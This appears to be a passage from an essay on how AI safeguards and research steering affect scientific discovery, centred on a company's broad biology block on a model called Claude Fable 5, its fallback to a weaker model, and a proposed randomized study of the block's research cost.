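Safeguards that barely reduce capability weaken one worry about steering, that any restriction makes an agent less able. Refusal training changes a model far more than a sentence naming a research problem does, and with careful methods even refusal training leaves reasoning nearly intact. If a company wanted to train a model to prefer certain problems, instead of just telling it what to work on, it could measure the alignment tax (the capability lost to that training) in the usual way. The refusal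 results suggest this loss could be small.

Measurements of the alignment tax don't address the concern, raised by research on funding, that steering leads to fewer discoveries. The Air Force's narrow competitions seem to have failed mainly because officials didn't know what firms could offer, and testing the firms' engineers would not have revealed that problem. The August comparison of agents with and without human ideas is more relevant than these measurements, but people had assigned the problem in both groups.

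### Blocking a whole field

The distinction disappears when a safeguard blocks an entire subject. The safeguard sets $s_q$ to zero for every question in that subject, so a sensible director stops spending runs there and $a_q$ falls to zero as well. In the example, blocking biology and moving its 50 runs to mathematics gives an expected worth of 10, the same as steering the agent toward mathematics.

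Anthropic came close to doing this with Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent them to the less capable Claude Opus 5 instead. In August, an update to the safeguard reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Most of the reduction was in health questions, clinical work and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic said the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". An 85% reduction in blocked requests can therefore do little for research biologists.

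Anthropic's later guidance, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, also covers Fable 5.1. The other restricted areas it lists include offensive security techniques and a narrow set of AI development tasks, such as designing chips for machine learning. The safeguards check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document that an agent opens can trigger a block. Programs that use the model through Anthropic's programming interface switch to a weaker model only if the developer sets this up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped during harmless tasks.

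Because of the fallback to Opus 5, the block loses fewer discoveries than a complete ban would. If Fable 5 would make ten discoveries in virology and Opus 5 would make seven with the same budget, the block loses three. Those three may be the most important, though, since a more capable model is most useful on the problems a weaker one can't solve. Anthropic says a narrower safeguard would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the broad block lost some discoveries in biology but may have allowed earlier discoveries in other fields.

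A company that blocks a field also affects every laboratory using its model, whereas a director who assigns agents a poor problem wastes only one laboratory's computing time. Scientists can turn to a rival's model, as in the test of the sequencing question, but only if the rival hasn't blocked the same field. If several leading companies blocked it, the effect would resemble a single central plan for that field, even though none of them intended to plan research.

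The block may still be justified. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else, and preventing even one such attack could justify losing many discoveries. But Anthropic should count the research missed because of the block, which neither a refusal rate nor a benchmark score can measure.

Anthropic may be able to measure how its biology safeguards affect research. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. If more laboratories qualified than the program could take at once, Anthropic could admit them in random order. Outside experts could later compare the research of laboratories admitted early with that of laboratories still waiting. Unlike a benchmark, this comparison would reflect projects that the waiting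 laboratories never attempted.
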